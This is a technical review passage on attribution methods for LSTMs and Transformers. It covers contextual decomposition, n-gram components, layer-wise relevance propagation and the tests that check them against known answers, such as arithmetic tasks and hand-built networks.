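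To find phrases, they collect runs of consecutive words that all score above 1.1 for some class. They multiply the word scores within each run, average the result over every occurrence of the phrase, and rank the phrases by comparing the averages for the two classes. The ranked list then serves as a classifier that searches a text for each phrase in order and returns the class of the first one it finds.

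Besides Yelp and SST, they used WikiMovies, which has more than 100,000 questions about films, each paired with Wikipedia articles that contain the answer. Each phrase for this task ends at a candidate answer, as in "film adapted from" followed by a name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Classifier | Yelp | SST | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from adjusted scores | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
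| Rules from plain cell differences | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

The extracted phrases look sensible, such as "not worth the money" for negative Yelp reviews and "never catches fire" for negative film reviews. But on SST the rules do worse than a naive Bayes classifier on a bag of words, which reached 82.6%. One rule treats "mess" as negative, so it misclassifies a review that calls a film a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess", which the LSTM gets right. Murdoch and Szlam also measured accuracy against the correct labels, so the table doesn't show how often the rules agree with the LSTM.

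A phrase's score here is just the product of its words' scores. The cell's change at "good" depends on the earlier words, so the score of "good" already reflects any "not" before it. The method therefore can't separate what each word contributes from what the combination adds.

### How contextual decomposition works

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, score the phrase as a unit. They write

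$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t.$$

The phrase part $\beta$ is meant to contain what comes from the phrase alone. The rest, $\gamma$, contains everything else, including the effects that the phrase and other words produce together. Both parts start at zero, and the method updates them at every token:

1. Each gate applies a sigmoid to a sum of four inputs: $Wx_t$ from the current token, $U\beta_{t-1}$ from the phrase part, $U\gamma_{t-1}$ from the rest, and the bias. The new content $\tilde c_t$ applies a tanh to a sum of the same kind. Divide the value of each activation among its four inputs.
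2. In the cell update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$, replace each factor by the sum of its shares and multiply out.
3. Give the phrase part every product whose factors come only from the phrase or from a bias, except products of two biases. The current token counts as part of the phrase only if it lies inside it. All other products go to the rest.
4. Divide $\tanh(c_t)$ between $\beta^c_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$, and multiply both shares by the actual output gate $o_t$.

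After the last token, $w^\top\beta_T$ is the phrase's score. The method leaves the network unchanged, but it needs a separate pass over the text for each phrase.

Dividing an activation is difficult because the effect of one input depends on which others are already there. Murdoch and colleagues borrow the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each player with what they add to a group, averaged over all the orders in which the players could arrive. With two inputs $a$ and $b$, the share of $a$ is

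$$L(a) = \tfrac12\left[\tanh(a) - \tanh(0)\right] + \tfrac12\left[\tanh(a+b) - \tanh(b)\right].$$

For example, when the one-unit Elman network with $u = 0.8$ reads "good" in "not good", the tanh receives 1 from "good" and −0.370 from the earlier state, so its value is $\tanh(0.630) = 0.558$.

| Order of arrival | Share of "good" | Share of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0.762 | −0.203 |
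| "not", then "good" | 0.912 | −0.354 |
| Average | 0.837 | −0.279 |

Each row adds up to 0.558. Four inputs have 24 possible orders, but Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always put the bias first, which leaves six. A sigmoid is ½ at an input of zero, so the bias's share must also include this ½ for the shares to add up to the gate.

### Who gets the cross terms

Multiplying out the gates produces cross terms, products of a share from the phrase and a share from other words. Take an LSTM with one unit that is reading "good" after "not". Suppose the input gate is 0.4, made up of 0.5 from its starting value, 0.2 from "good" and −0.3 from "not". The new content is 0.8, made up of 0.9 from "good" and −0.1 from "not". Their product, 0.32, expands into six terms:

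| Share of the gate | Times 0.9 from "good" | Times −0.1 from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, starting value | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.2, from "good" | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| −0.3, from "not" | −0.27 | 0.03 |

The cross terms are −0.27 and −0.02. The −0.27 term is a form of negation, because "not" lowers the gate through which "good" enters the cell.

To keep the arithmetic short, let the forget gate be closed and the output gate fully open, so the hidden state is $\tanh(0.32) = 0.31$. The parts of this state depend on who receives the cross terms:

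| Rule for the cross terms | Part for "good" | Part for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Both to "not" | 0.58 | −0.27 |
| Both to "good" | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Each to the word that supplies the content | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| Half to each word | 0.46 | −0.15 |

Every row adds up to 0.31, and the network computed the same gate and content in all four cases. Contextual decomposition always assigns the cross terms to the rest, so it produces the top row when "good" is the phrase and the row below it when "not" is the phrase. Any rule for dividing the cross terms is a convention, as is any rule for dividing the products of two n-gram components in a second-order expansion, and we cannot tell which rule is right from the total.

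Researchers have often chosen rules by their results. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to image networks. The original rules worked poorly on deep networks, so they replaced two of them. The new rules divide each bias in proportion to the size of the two parts, and compute the phrase part of an activation by applying the activation function to the phrase part of its input alone. The other part is whatever remains of the activation, so the two sum exactly, but they would do so for any choice of phrase part.

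Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) faced a similar choice when they adapted the method to Transformers in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*. They use it to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, and say that the right starting split can be subtle and depend on the task. They often start from the difference between a component's activation and its average over many texts. Hong and colleagues also compared several ways of dividing a neuron's output besides the softmax they adopted.

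Hsu and colleagues used a better check than whether the scores add up. They disabled everything outside the circuit and compared the output with the full network's. Their circuits reproduced the original behaviour with fewer components than circuits from two competing methods. This supports using the method to find important components, but it doesn't confirm the size of each score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. The theorem may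 not apply directly to contextual decomposition, which averages over orderings inside each activation rather than over the network as a whole.

### Results on sentiment

Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs trained on SST (87.2% accurate) and Yelp (95.4%). They first compared word scores with the weights of a logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives each word one fixed weight. For other methods that didn't score phrases directly, the researchers added up the word scores. "Leave one out" measures the change in the output after replacing a word's embedding with zeros.

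| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposing phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Leave one out | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Murdoch and Szlam's cell scores | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Contextual decomposition leads slightly on SST and comes second on Yelp, but the correlations are weak evidence. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object that a bag-of-words model ignores word order and context, while an LSTM can use both. A faithful score for "good" after "not" may well differ from the word's fixed weight in the bag-of-words model.

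The last column of the table uses SST reviews in which a phrase making up one third to two thirds of the text has the opposite sentiment to the whole. In one of them, a reviewer praises an actress and then complains about her choice of films. Murdoch and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores for positive and negative phrases. This gap is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It was 0.74 for contextual decomposition and 0.61 for the next best method. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. Its scores seem to follow the sentiment of the whole review, as one would expect if context affects them strongly.

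For negation, Murdoch and colleagues searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film". They subtracted the scores of the negation and of the negated words from the score of the whole phrase:

$$\text{interaction} = s(\text{not good}) - s(\text{not}) - s(\text{good}).$$

In the one-unit LSTM, the same subtraction on the cell gives $0.32 - (-0.02) - 0.63 = -0.29$, which is the sum of the two cross terms. In the trained LSTM, the interaction scores for positive and negative negations were clearly separate and lay near opposite ends of the range for all short phrases. Leave one out was the only other method that could produce interaction scores, but many of its scores fell near zero and the two groups overlapped. Murdoch and colleagues plot these distributions but give no error rate.

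They also used the phrase part $\beta_T$ as a vector for the phrase. The interaction vectors closest to the one for "not bad" were those for "never dull" and "n't drag", so the network seems to process different negations in similar ways.

The phrase tests always compare the scores with human labels. Agreement shows that the scores are plausible, and the network's high accuracy makes it more likely that they are also faithful. But a phrase's label describes what the phrase means to a reader by itself, and Arras and colleagues point out that such labels also don't account for the rest of the sentence.

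### Phrase parts and n-gram components

| | N-gram components | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Which phrases | Only those that end at the current token | Any run of words in the text |
| What adds up | One part for each n-gram | The phrase part and the rest |
| Accuracy of the sum | Approximate, with a remainder at every token | Exact |
| Effect of words outside the phrase | None | Affects the phrase part |
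| Networks | Any recurrent network with a differentiable update | Originally LSTMs only |

The score of "not good" also covers different things in the two methods. The phrase part for "not good" includes both words and their interaction. If the text contains only these two words and the LSTM has no biases, the phrase part is the entire hidden state. The bigram component leaves out the separate term for "good", so it is closer to the score of "not" plus the interaction.

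The two parts of a contextual decomposition sum exactly to the state, but the scores of separate phrases generally do not, because each score omits the phrase's interactions with the others. In the cell of the one-unit LSTM, "not" and "good" separately score −0.02 and 0.63, which sum to 0.61, but the cell's actual value is 0.32.

### Number and gender in a language model

Assigning every cross term to the rest can shrink the phrase part too quickly in long texts. After the phrase ends, later words still control the forget gate, but the method excludes their share of the gate from the phrase part. If the gate has no bias, and we ignore the phrase's own influence on the gate and anything that returns through the hidden state, the phrase part keeps about half of its cell content at each token, so 0.1% is left after ten tokens. If the actual gate stays at 0.95 over those tokens, the cell still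 holds 60% of what the phrase added.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, noticed this problem when they studied how a network chooses between "greet" and "greets" in sentences such as "The boys near the car greet". The right form depends on "boys", but the words in between determine when that information affects the prediction. They therefore generalised the method by making the assignment of cross terms adjustable. Their main version uses the content rule from the one-unit LSTM, which assigns a product to the phrase if the phrase supplies the content, even when other words supply the gate.

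They applied it to a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 units per layer that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. For each sentence, they scored the correct and wrong verb forms using only one part of the state and checked whether the correct form scored higher. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. "Biases only" covers the biases of the gates and the new content, plus the starting state.

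| Subject, intervening noun | Full network | Subject's part | Biases only | Subject's part without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The biases alone almost always favour a singular verb. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network defaults to a singular verb and predicts a plural one only when the subject provides evidence for it. Frequency doesn't explain this default, since the plural forms of these verbs were more than five times as common in the training text as the singular forms.

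Jumelet and colleagues found a similar default for pronouns in sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she", with 500 sentences for each combination of genders. When both people were female, the network scored "he" above "she" in only 1.2% of cases, but in 84.6% when they replaced the clearly gendered words with job titles that people associate with women, such as "nurse". The biases alone always favoured "he". The part due to a female subject favoured "he" in 77.2% of the sentences with two women, but in only 0.8% once they left out the readout's own bias, which is higher for "he".

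These percentages depend on the rule for dividing activations. Jumelet and colleagues discovered after peer review that always putting the bias first, as Murdoch and colleagues had done, gives biases a larger share, so they recomputed everything with all orderings. On the simplest sentences, the accuracy of the subject's part without biases rose from 7.7% to 69.7% for singular subjects and from 65.7% to 100% for plural ones. In both versions, singular verbs depend more on the biases than plural verbs do, so the conclusion about the default still holds. But these accuracies don't measure how strong the default is, because changing the rule moved one of them by 62 points in the same network.

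The evidence also comes from reading out parts of the state rather than altering the network. If the biases do encode singular as the default, changing them and rerunning the network should shift its verb predictions.

### Using the interactions as a measure

If scores of separate phrases fail to add up because of interactions, the gap can serve as a measurement. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, define the interdependence of two sets of words $A$ and $B$ as

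$$\mathrm{DI}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert \beta_{A\cup B} - (\beta_A + \beta_B)\rVert}{\lVert \beta_{A\cup B}\rVert},$$

where each $\beta$ is the phrase part of the hidden state for the words in its subscript. A value of 0 means that the words contribute independently. For "not" and "good" in the one-unit LSTM, the value is about 0.8.

They trained an LSTM with 400 units on WikiText-2 and measured the interdependence of word pairs in sentences with known grammatical structure. The grammatical distance between two words is the number of links between them in the sentence's dependency tree, which connects each word to the word it modifies. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions" but four from "the", although "the" is only two words away. Pairs close together in the text had higher interdependence. Among pairs the same number of words apart, interdependence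 generally fell as grammatical distance grew. The pattern held for content words and function words. This suggests that the network combines words partly along grammatical lines, which a measure based on n-gram length alone would miss.

Saphra and Lopez then used artificial text to study how LSTMs learn long-range relations, such as "either" predicting "or". They generated a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and inserted 1,000 instances of a rule in which an opening symbol is followed by a fixed number of tokens and then a closing symbol. The tokens in between were random in one version and came from a list of 100 phrases in the other. Those phrases also occurred often elsewhere in the text, so the network could learn them separately.

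When Saphra and Lopez put new tokens between the opening and closing symbols, the network trained with familiar phrases did not predict the closing symbol. This result alone suggests that the network had memorised the symbol together with the phrases. But the phrase part for the opening symbol alone did predict the closing symbol, and did so earlier in training than in the network trained with random tokens. Interdependence between the opening symbol and the phrase was also higher with familiar phrases, and grew during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs learn long relations by building on short sequences they already know.

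Familiar phrases also produce smaller gradients, and Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that this alone could explain the faster learning. The network's predictions on new tokens were poor, so the claim that it had learned the rule rests on the phrase part. A different way of dividing the cross terms would assign a different amount to the opening symbol. In Saphra and Lopez's networks, the two parts matched the logits to within 0.001% on average, but they note that this figure doesn't measure errors in how the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions.

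### Phrase scores that change with the context

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that the phrase part also depends on words outside the phrase. The formula for dividing a tanh uses the other input, $b$, to compute the share of $a$, so that share changes with the surrounding words. In the one-unit Elman network, the share of "good" is 0.76 by itself, 0.84 after a word that contributes −0.37, and 0.64 after one that contributes +0.37. The version of Singh and colleagues has the same problem, because the way it divides each bias depends on the size of the rest.

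This matters for interactions. If $s(\text{good})$ already depends on "not", subtracting it from the score of "not good" doesn't give a clean measure of what the combination adds. Jin and colleagues propose to average over contexts instead. For a phrase $p$ in texts $x$ that contain it, they define its importance as the expected drop in the logit $s$ after masking the phrase:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[s(x) - s(x \setminus p) \,\middle|\, p \subseteq x\right].$$

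In practice, two algorithms use 20 copies of the text, each with the ten words adjacent to the phrase replaced by samples from a language model. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) masks the phrase in each copy and averages the changes in the logit. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) keeps the layer-by-layer split but averages the shares of each activation over the copies.

They tested these on an LSTM and on BERT, a pretrained Transformer, after training both on whole SST sentences without the phrase labels. The table shows how strongly word scores correlate with the weights of a linear model, and phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings.

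| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Version of Singh and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Phrase given to the network alone | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The rules that Singh and colleagues developed for image networks do much worse than the original rules on the LSTM but better on BERT, so neither set is best for both kinds of network.

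For the LSTM, the third row is the most relevant to n-grams. Giving the network only "not good" yields $w^\top H(\text{not good})$, the readout of the state from which one can build the exact, context-independent differences. This score beats contextual decomposition on the LSTM and almost matches the sampling methods on phrases. On BERT it falls well behind them, possibly because a short fragment is unlike the full sentences BERT trained on.

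Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations by how much each would make them trust the model. SOC ranked significantly above Singh and colleagues' version on BERT, and SCD ranked significantly above contextual decomposition on an LSTM that identifies relations between people and organisations. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, such rankings measure plausibility.

The correlations favor scores that ignore context, because a linear model gives each word the same weight everywhere and the treebank rates phrases out of context. Such scores are suitable for describing what a network has learned about a phrase in general. Explaining a single prediction may require scores that vary with context, for example if the LSTM treats "good" differently after "not". A task with a known correct answer avoids the need for human references. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that contextual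 decomposition passes such a test on addition but fails it on subtraction.

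## Tests of decompositions against known answers

Some researchers test attribution scores against known answers by training networks on tasks with a simple formula, which supplies the correct scores. Others set a network's weights by hand, so they know how it reaches its output.

### Addition and subtraction

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit and 17 parameters to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each position in the sequence holds a pair of values. At two random positions, the first value is one of the numbers to add or subtract and the second is zero. Everywhere else, the first value is zero and the second is a random distractor. At the end, the network has to output $n_a + n_b$ or $n_a - n_b$, where $n_a$ is the number that came earlier. For each task, Arras and colleagues kept 50 networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001 and tested them on longer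 sequences than those used in training.

A correct score for $n_a$ rises and falls with $n_a$, so their correlation across test sequences should be +100%. For $n_b$, the correlation should be +100% on addition and −100% on subtraction.

The methods under test included contextual decomposition and three others:

- Gradient times input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it.
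- Occlusion, the same method as leave one out, replaces an input with zeros.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each sum's relevance in proportion to its terms.

In the one-unit Elman network, LRP gives the same split as the ratio rule $\tanh(a)/a$. In an LSTM, LRP also needs a rule for products of a gate and the content it scales. The table gives the correlations in percent, with $n_a$ before the slash and $n_b$ after it. The last two columns come from a separate test on film reviews.

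| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Deleting supporting words | Deleting opposing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 / 99.997 | −25.9 / −50.0 | 92 | 36 |
| LRP, content takes all | 99.995 / 99.995 | 98.5 / −99.3 | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, gate and content share equally | 29.0 / 51.5 | 7.7 / −28.9 | −3 | 3 |
| LRP, shares proportional to values | 0.8 / 10.1 | 3.1 / −8.4 | 15 | 11 |
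| Gradient times input | 99.96 / 99.95 | 97.9 / −98.8 | 66 | 31 |
| Occlusion | 99.99 / 99.99 | 99.0 / −69.0 | 96 | 50 |

Contextual decomposition was nearly perfect on addition but failed on subtraction, where even the sign for $n_a$ was wrong on average. Its results varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 39 and 29 points. It assigned about half of the relevance to distractors.

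The three LRP rules all distribute the same total relevance, but only one passes the subtraction test. That rule assigns no relevance to the gates, which amounts to fixing each gate at the value it takes on the input and linearising the network around its activations on that input. Its success is good evidence for this kind of decomposition, at least in very small LSTMs.

Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because the gates saturate, which makes the method's division of each activation inaccurate. The cross terms may also contribute. Order doesn't matter in addition, but in subtraction the network has to handle the later number differently because another number came before it. Some of the later number's effect may therefore pass through products of terms from both numbers, which contextual decomposition leaves out of the phrase part. Nobody seems to have tested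 these two explanations separately.

### Why the word-deletion test disagrees

For the test on film reviews, Arras and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST-5. They deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences that were at least ten words long. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted the words with the highest scores for the true class and measured how far accuracy fell. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the words with the lowest scores and measured how far accuracy rose. On their scale, deleting random words scores 0, and a probability-based version of occlusion scores 100.

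The supporting-words test and the subtraction test require different things of a method. Contextual decomposition scores 92 on supporting words but fails at subtraction, while gradient times input scores only 66 on supporting words but passes subtraction.

To do well on the word-deletion test, a method only has to rank a few influential words highest. The sizes of their scores can be wrong, and so can most of the other scores. The arithmetic test, by contrast, checks the size and sign of both scores. Sentiment classification is also more like addition than subtraction, because a bag of words classifies most reviews correctly.

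The deletion test also favours occlusion, because occlusion measures nearly the same thing. Occlusion therefore sets the top of the test's scale by construction, but on the subtraction task it assigns only a quarter of its relevance to the two numbers that matter. Arras and colleagues suggest that the network responds unreliably when one number is missing, because every training sequence contained two. If so, occlusion correctly measures the network's response to an incomplete input, but that response doesn't show how the network handles complete ones.

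*On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) also tests an additive split of the hidden state by deleting the highest-scoring sentence and checking the effect on the prediction. A version of the split that ignored forgetting did worse, so deletion can expose some errors.

Arras and colleagues also tested their sentiment network on short negations. They put negation words that the network classifies as neutral in front of 50 strongly negative words. The network classified 81% of the resulting phrases as negative, 18% as very negative and only 1% as neutral. An explanation in which "not" reverses "bad" would therefore be wrong about this network, even though it would look right to an English speaker.

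### Networks built by hand

A network that outputs $n_a - n_b$ may still compute it in an unexpected way. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, removed this uncertainty by writing the weights of four LSTMs by hand. They solve three tasks perfectly:

- Counting: decide whether a string of a's and b's has more a's. One unit goes up by a fixed amount for each a and down by the same amount for each b.
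- Subsequences: decide whether a string contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", with or without other letters in between. One network uses seven counters, and another simulates a finite-state automaton.
- Brackets: name the closing bracket that must come next. The network stores the open brackets on a stack.

Hao tested occlusion, gradient times input, LRP with content taking all, saliency (the derivative alone) and integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. Only gradient times input and integrated gradients gave fully correct scores, and only for the counter network. On the bracket network, all three gradient-based methods gave zero to every symbol, because its activations are so saturated that the derivatives vanish.

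The two subsequence networks classify every string identically, but the methods' scores differ greatly between them. Hao compared the methods by repeatedly deleting the symbol with the highest score until no target subsequence remained. The table gives the average percentage of the string deleted, where lower is better.

| Method | Counters | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
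| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

On the automaton, every method except occlusion does about as badly as random deletion. Saliency, gradient times input and LRP score only the last symbol.

LRP was also sensitive to changes to the network that didn't affect its predictions. In the counter, it gave zero to every symbol of a prefix with equally many a's and b's. Hao tested whether loosening the gates slightly would stop this. The zeros appeared for 22% of test strings with gates at 0.999 and for 99.8% with gates even closer to 1, although both versions of the network classified every test string correctly.

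Some of these failures depend on what a score is supposed to mean. For "acb", LRP gives the counter-based network's "a" a score of zero, while Hao expects a positive score because "ab" needs both letters. In this network, "a" opens an input gate and "b" then raises the counter through it. The LRP rule that passed the subtraction test gives gates no credit, so a token that only operates a gate scores zero, and "b" receives all the credit.

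With a trained language model, one cannot tell whether an odd score comes from the method or the network. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, applied LRP to an LSTM that chooses between singular and plural verbs. In two-word openings such as "The senators", the model always chose the right form, but the noun got the larger score in only 65% of cases. "The" is the same before singular and plural nouns, so the model may use it anyway, or LRP may score it too high. The model was more accurate on sentence types where the subject more often had the top score. Hao takes this as evidence that the model identifies subjects, but this assumes the scores are sound.

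### N-gram components in the counter

No published study seems to have tested Sun and Lu's components on networks whose workings are known. The results below come from a new calculation that puts Hao's published weights into Sun and Lu's formulas for the LSTM.

In the counter, the gates are always at $\sigma(50)$, which is effectively 1. The new content is $\tanh(0.5) = 0.462$ for "a" and −0.462 for "b". Neither the gates nor the new content depends on the earlier state, so the cell update is linear and has no remainder. The cell half of a component is 0.462 if its n-gram starts with "a" and −0.462 if it starts with "b". These parts add up exactly to the cell state, which is $0.462(n_a - n_b)$ after $n_a$ a's and $n_b$ b's.

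The hidden state is the tanh of the cell state, so the hidden halves do not add up exactly. The last token contributes ±0.432 and each earlier token ±0.376.

| String | Cell state | Hidden state | Context sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| aab | 0.462 | 0.432 | 0.320 |
| aaab | 0.924 | 0.728 | 0.696 |
| ten a's | 4.621 | 1.000 | 3.815 |

For ten a's, the context sum is almost four times the true state, but it still gives the right answer for every possible string. The network answers "true" when the hidden state exceeds 0.231, and the context sum is at least 0.320 when there are more a's and at most 0.056 otherwise.

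The scores are also close to what Hao expects, with nearly equal sizes and opposite signs for the two letters. But they don't measure the effect of n-grams. Only the first letter of the n-gram affects the value, so the components for "aab" and "abb" are identical. A researcher who saw a score for "aab" might look for an interaction between its letters, but this network has none.

### N-gram components in the automaton

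The automaton network has one hidden unit for every pair of automaton state and latest symbol. Exactly one unit is on at any time, with a value of about 0.64. The forget gate clears the whole cell at every step, so the earlier state affects the next one only through the input gate, which opens at the unit for the correct next state and closes at the others.

Sun and Lu's expansion evaluates this input gate at the zero state, which represents the automaton's starting state in this network. The input to each sigmoid is then +50 or −50, where the sigmoid's slope is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The recurrent weights into the gate are at most 100 in magnitude, so no entry of the token matrix exceeds about $1.5 \times 10^{-20}$ in magnitude. Every component longer than one token is therefore practically zero.

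The remaining term is $g(x_t)$, the state after reading only the last symbol. One symbol cannot contain a two-letter subsequence, so the context sum yields "false" for every string. The table shows this for "acb", which contains "ab" as a subsequence. Each entry is a part's contribution to the score for "true" minus its contribution to the score for "false".

| N-gram | Component | Exact difference |
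|---|---|---|
| b | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| cb | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| acb | 0.00 | 1.28 |
| Sum | −0.64 | 0.64 |

Running the network separately on "b", "cb" and "acb" gives the exact differences, which correctly place the change of answer at the longest n-gram. The components do not show this change at all. They fail in the same way on "ab", even though errors have little chance to build up over two tokens.

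Expanding around a different point would not help much. At the states this network visits, the gate's inputs have magnitudes of at least 14. The gate's response jumps abruptly and is almost flat on both sides of the jump, so the derivatives with respect to the earlier state are still below 0.0001.

Forgetting is not the underlying problem either, because the context sum also fails on Hao's counter-based network for the same task, where the forget gates stay open throughout. The input gates of the three counters that determine the answer are shut at the zero state, so the counters' components are practically zero too, and the context sum again always gives "false".

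A sum of n-gram components could solve this task in principle. An input switched affine network could use token matrices that move a mark from one automaton state to the next, as Foerster and colleagues' bracket counter does. Hao's LSTMs instead put the dependence on earlier symbols into saturated gates, where a first-order expansion cannot detect it. Gates in trained networks probably respond more gradually than Hao's. According to work that Hao cites, LSTMs readily learn to use cell units as counters. The components may therefore describe some units of a trained LSTM well and miss what others do.

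### Interactions with a known structure

The tests so far concern scores for single tokens, but Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested scores for pairs in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. They trained LSTMs with 20 hidden units to tell well-formed strings from copies with one symbol changed, until the networks made no mistakes on training or test strings. A network that makes no mistakes must have learned the rule, so the pairs of symbols that the rule connects should have the strongest interactions.

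Jumelet and Zuidema used two languages. In one, the first two symbols must match and the rest are random. In the other, two kinds of brackets must nest correctly. For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with all the others. A score of 1 means the correct partner always ranked first, and random rankings give about 0.5.

Measuring an interaction usually means replacing symbols with something neutral. The choice of replacement made a large difference. The table compares zeros with symbols from other well-formed strings and with brackets of the opposite kind.

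| Method | Matching symbols: zeros | Matching symbols: other strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: opposite kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Keep only the group (Archipelago) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

No method reliably found the right partners when the replacement was zeros. Replacing each bracket with the opposite kind worked perfectly for two of these methods, but this has no obvious counterpart in English. Plain second derivatives, which need no replacement, scored 0.93 on matching symbols but only 0.41 on brackets.

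The best choices did not carry over to a trained language model either. Jumelet and Zuidema repeated the test on RoBERTa, a pretrained Transformer, checking whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically. Zeros were now among the better replacements, scoring 0.70 to 0.75 with three of the four methods. The correct interactions are also less certain in this test, since a model can judge a sentence without following its grammatical tree.

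Sun and Lu's expansion around the zero state resembles a choice of replacement, because it treats an all-zero memory as neutral. Hao's automaton shows how misleading this assumption can be. Jumelet and Zuidema's test could apply only partly to the n-gram components. Each component covers an unbroken run of tokens ending at the current one, so none isolates the interaction between a bracket and its distant partner. Jumelet and Zuidema left out the extensions of contextual decomposition for a similar reason.

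### A theorem about scores that add up

The subtraction test and Hao's networks are particular cases. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues on complete and linear attribution methods is general. For a complete method, the scores for an input $x$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X).$$

A model with one input shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare $f(x) = x$ with $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. Near $x = 1$, however, the first function is increasing and the second is decreasing, so a user cannot tell from the score whether increasing the input would raise the output.

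Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for flexible models, any behaviour near $x$ can occur with any score, because the model can vary as needed between $x$ and the baseline. Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour. If the rule recognises every model of the first kind at least 90% of the time, it recognises some models of the second kind at most 10% of the time, which is no better than random guessing.

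This result covers the worst case and does not apply to linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in the average case. For the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with random $a$ and a suitable baseline, the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. On neural networks trained on real tabular and image data, integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing.

The theorem does not apply directly to n-gram components. Their sum differs from the trained network's output by the remainder, and each component belongs to several tokens rather than one input. The theorem also assumes that the user sees only the scores for one input, but someone who has the token vectors and token matrices can compute a new context sum for any edited text. This sum gives the exact output of a component-only network, and for a trained network it is as accurate as the approximation.

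It does apply in spirit to a list of polarity scores for a single review. Even if the scores add up to the logit, they do not show what would happen if a word changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it on changed inputs to find out.

### Interventions on the hidden state

One can also change the hidden state and let the network continue. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, did this with a small recurrent network that had learned to predict the next letter in sequences containing "ABCD". They recorded typical states for each letter, replaced the current state with one of them, and supplied the letter that normally follows. The prediction changed as expected. For example, given the state for "A" and the input "B", the network predicted "C".

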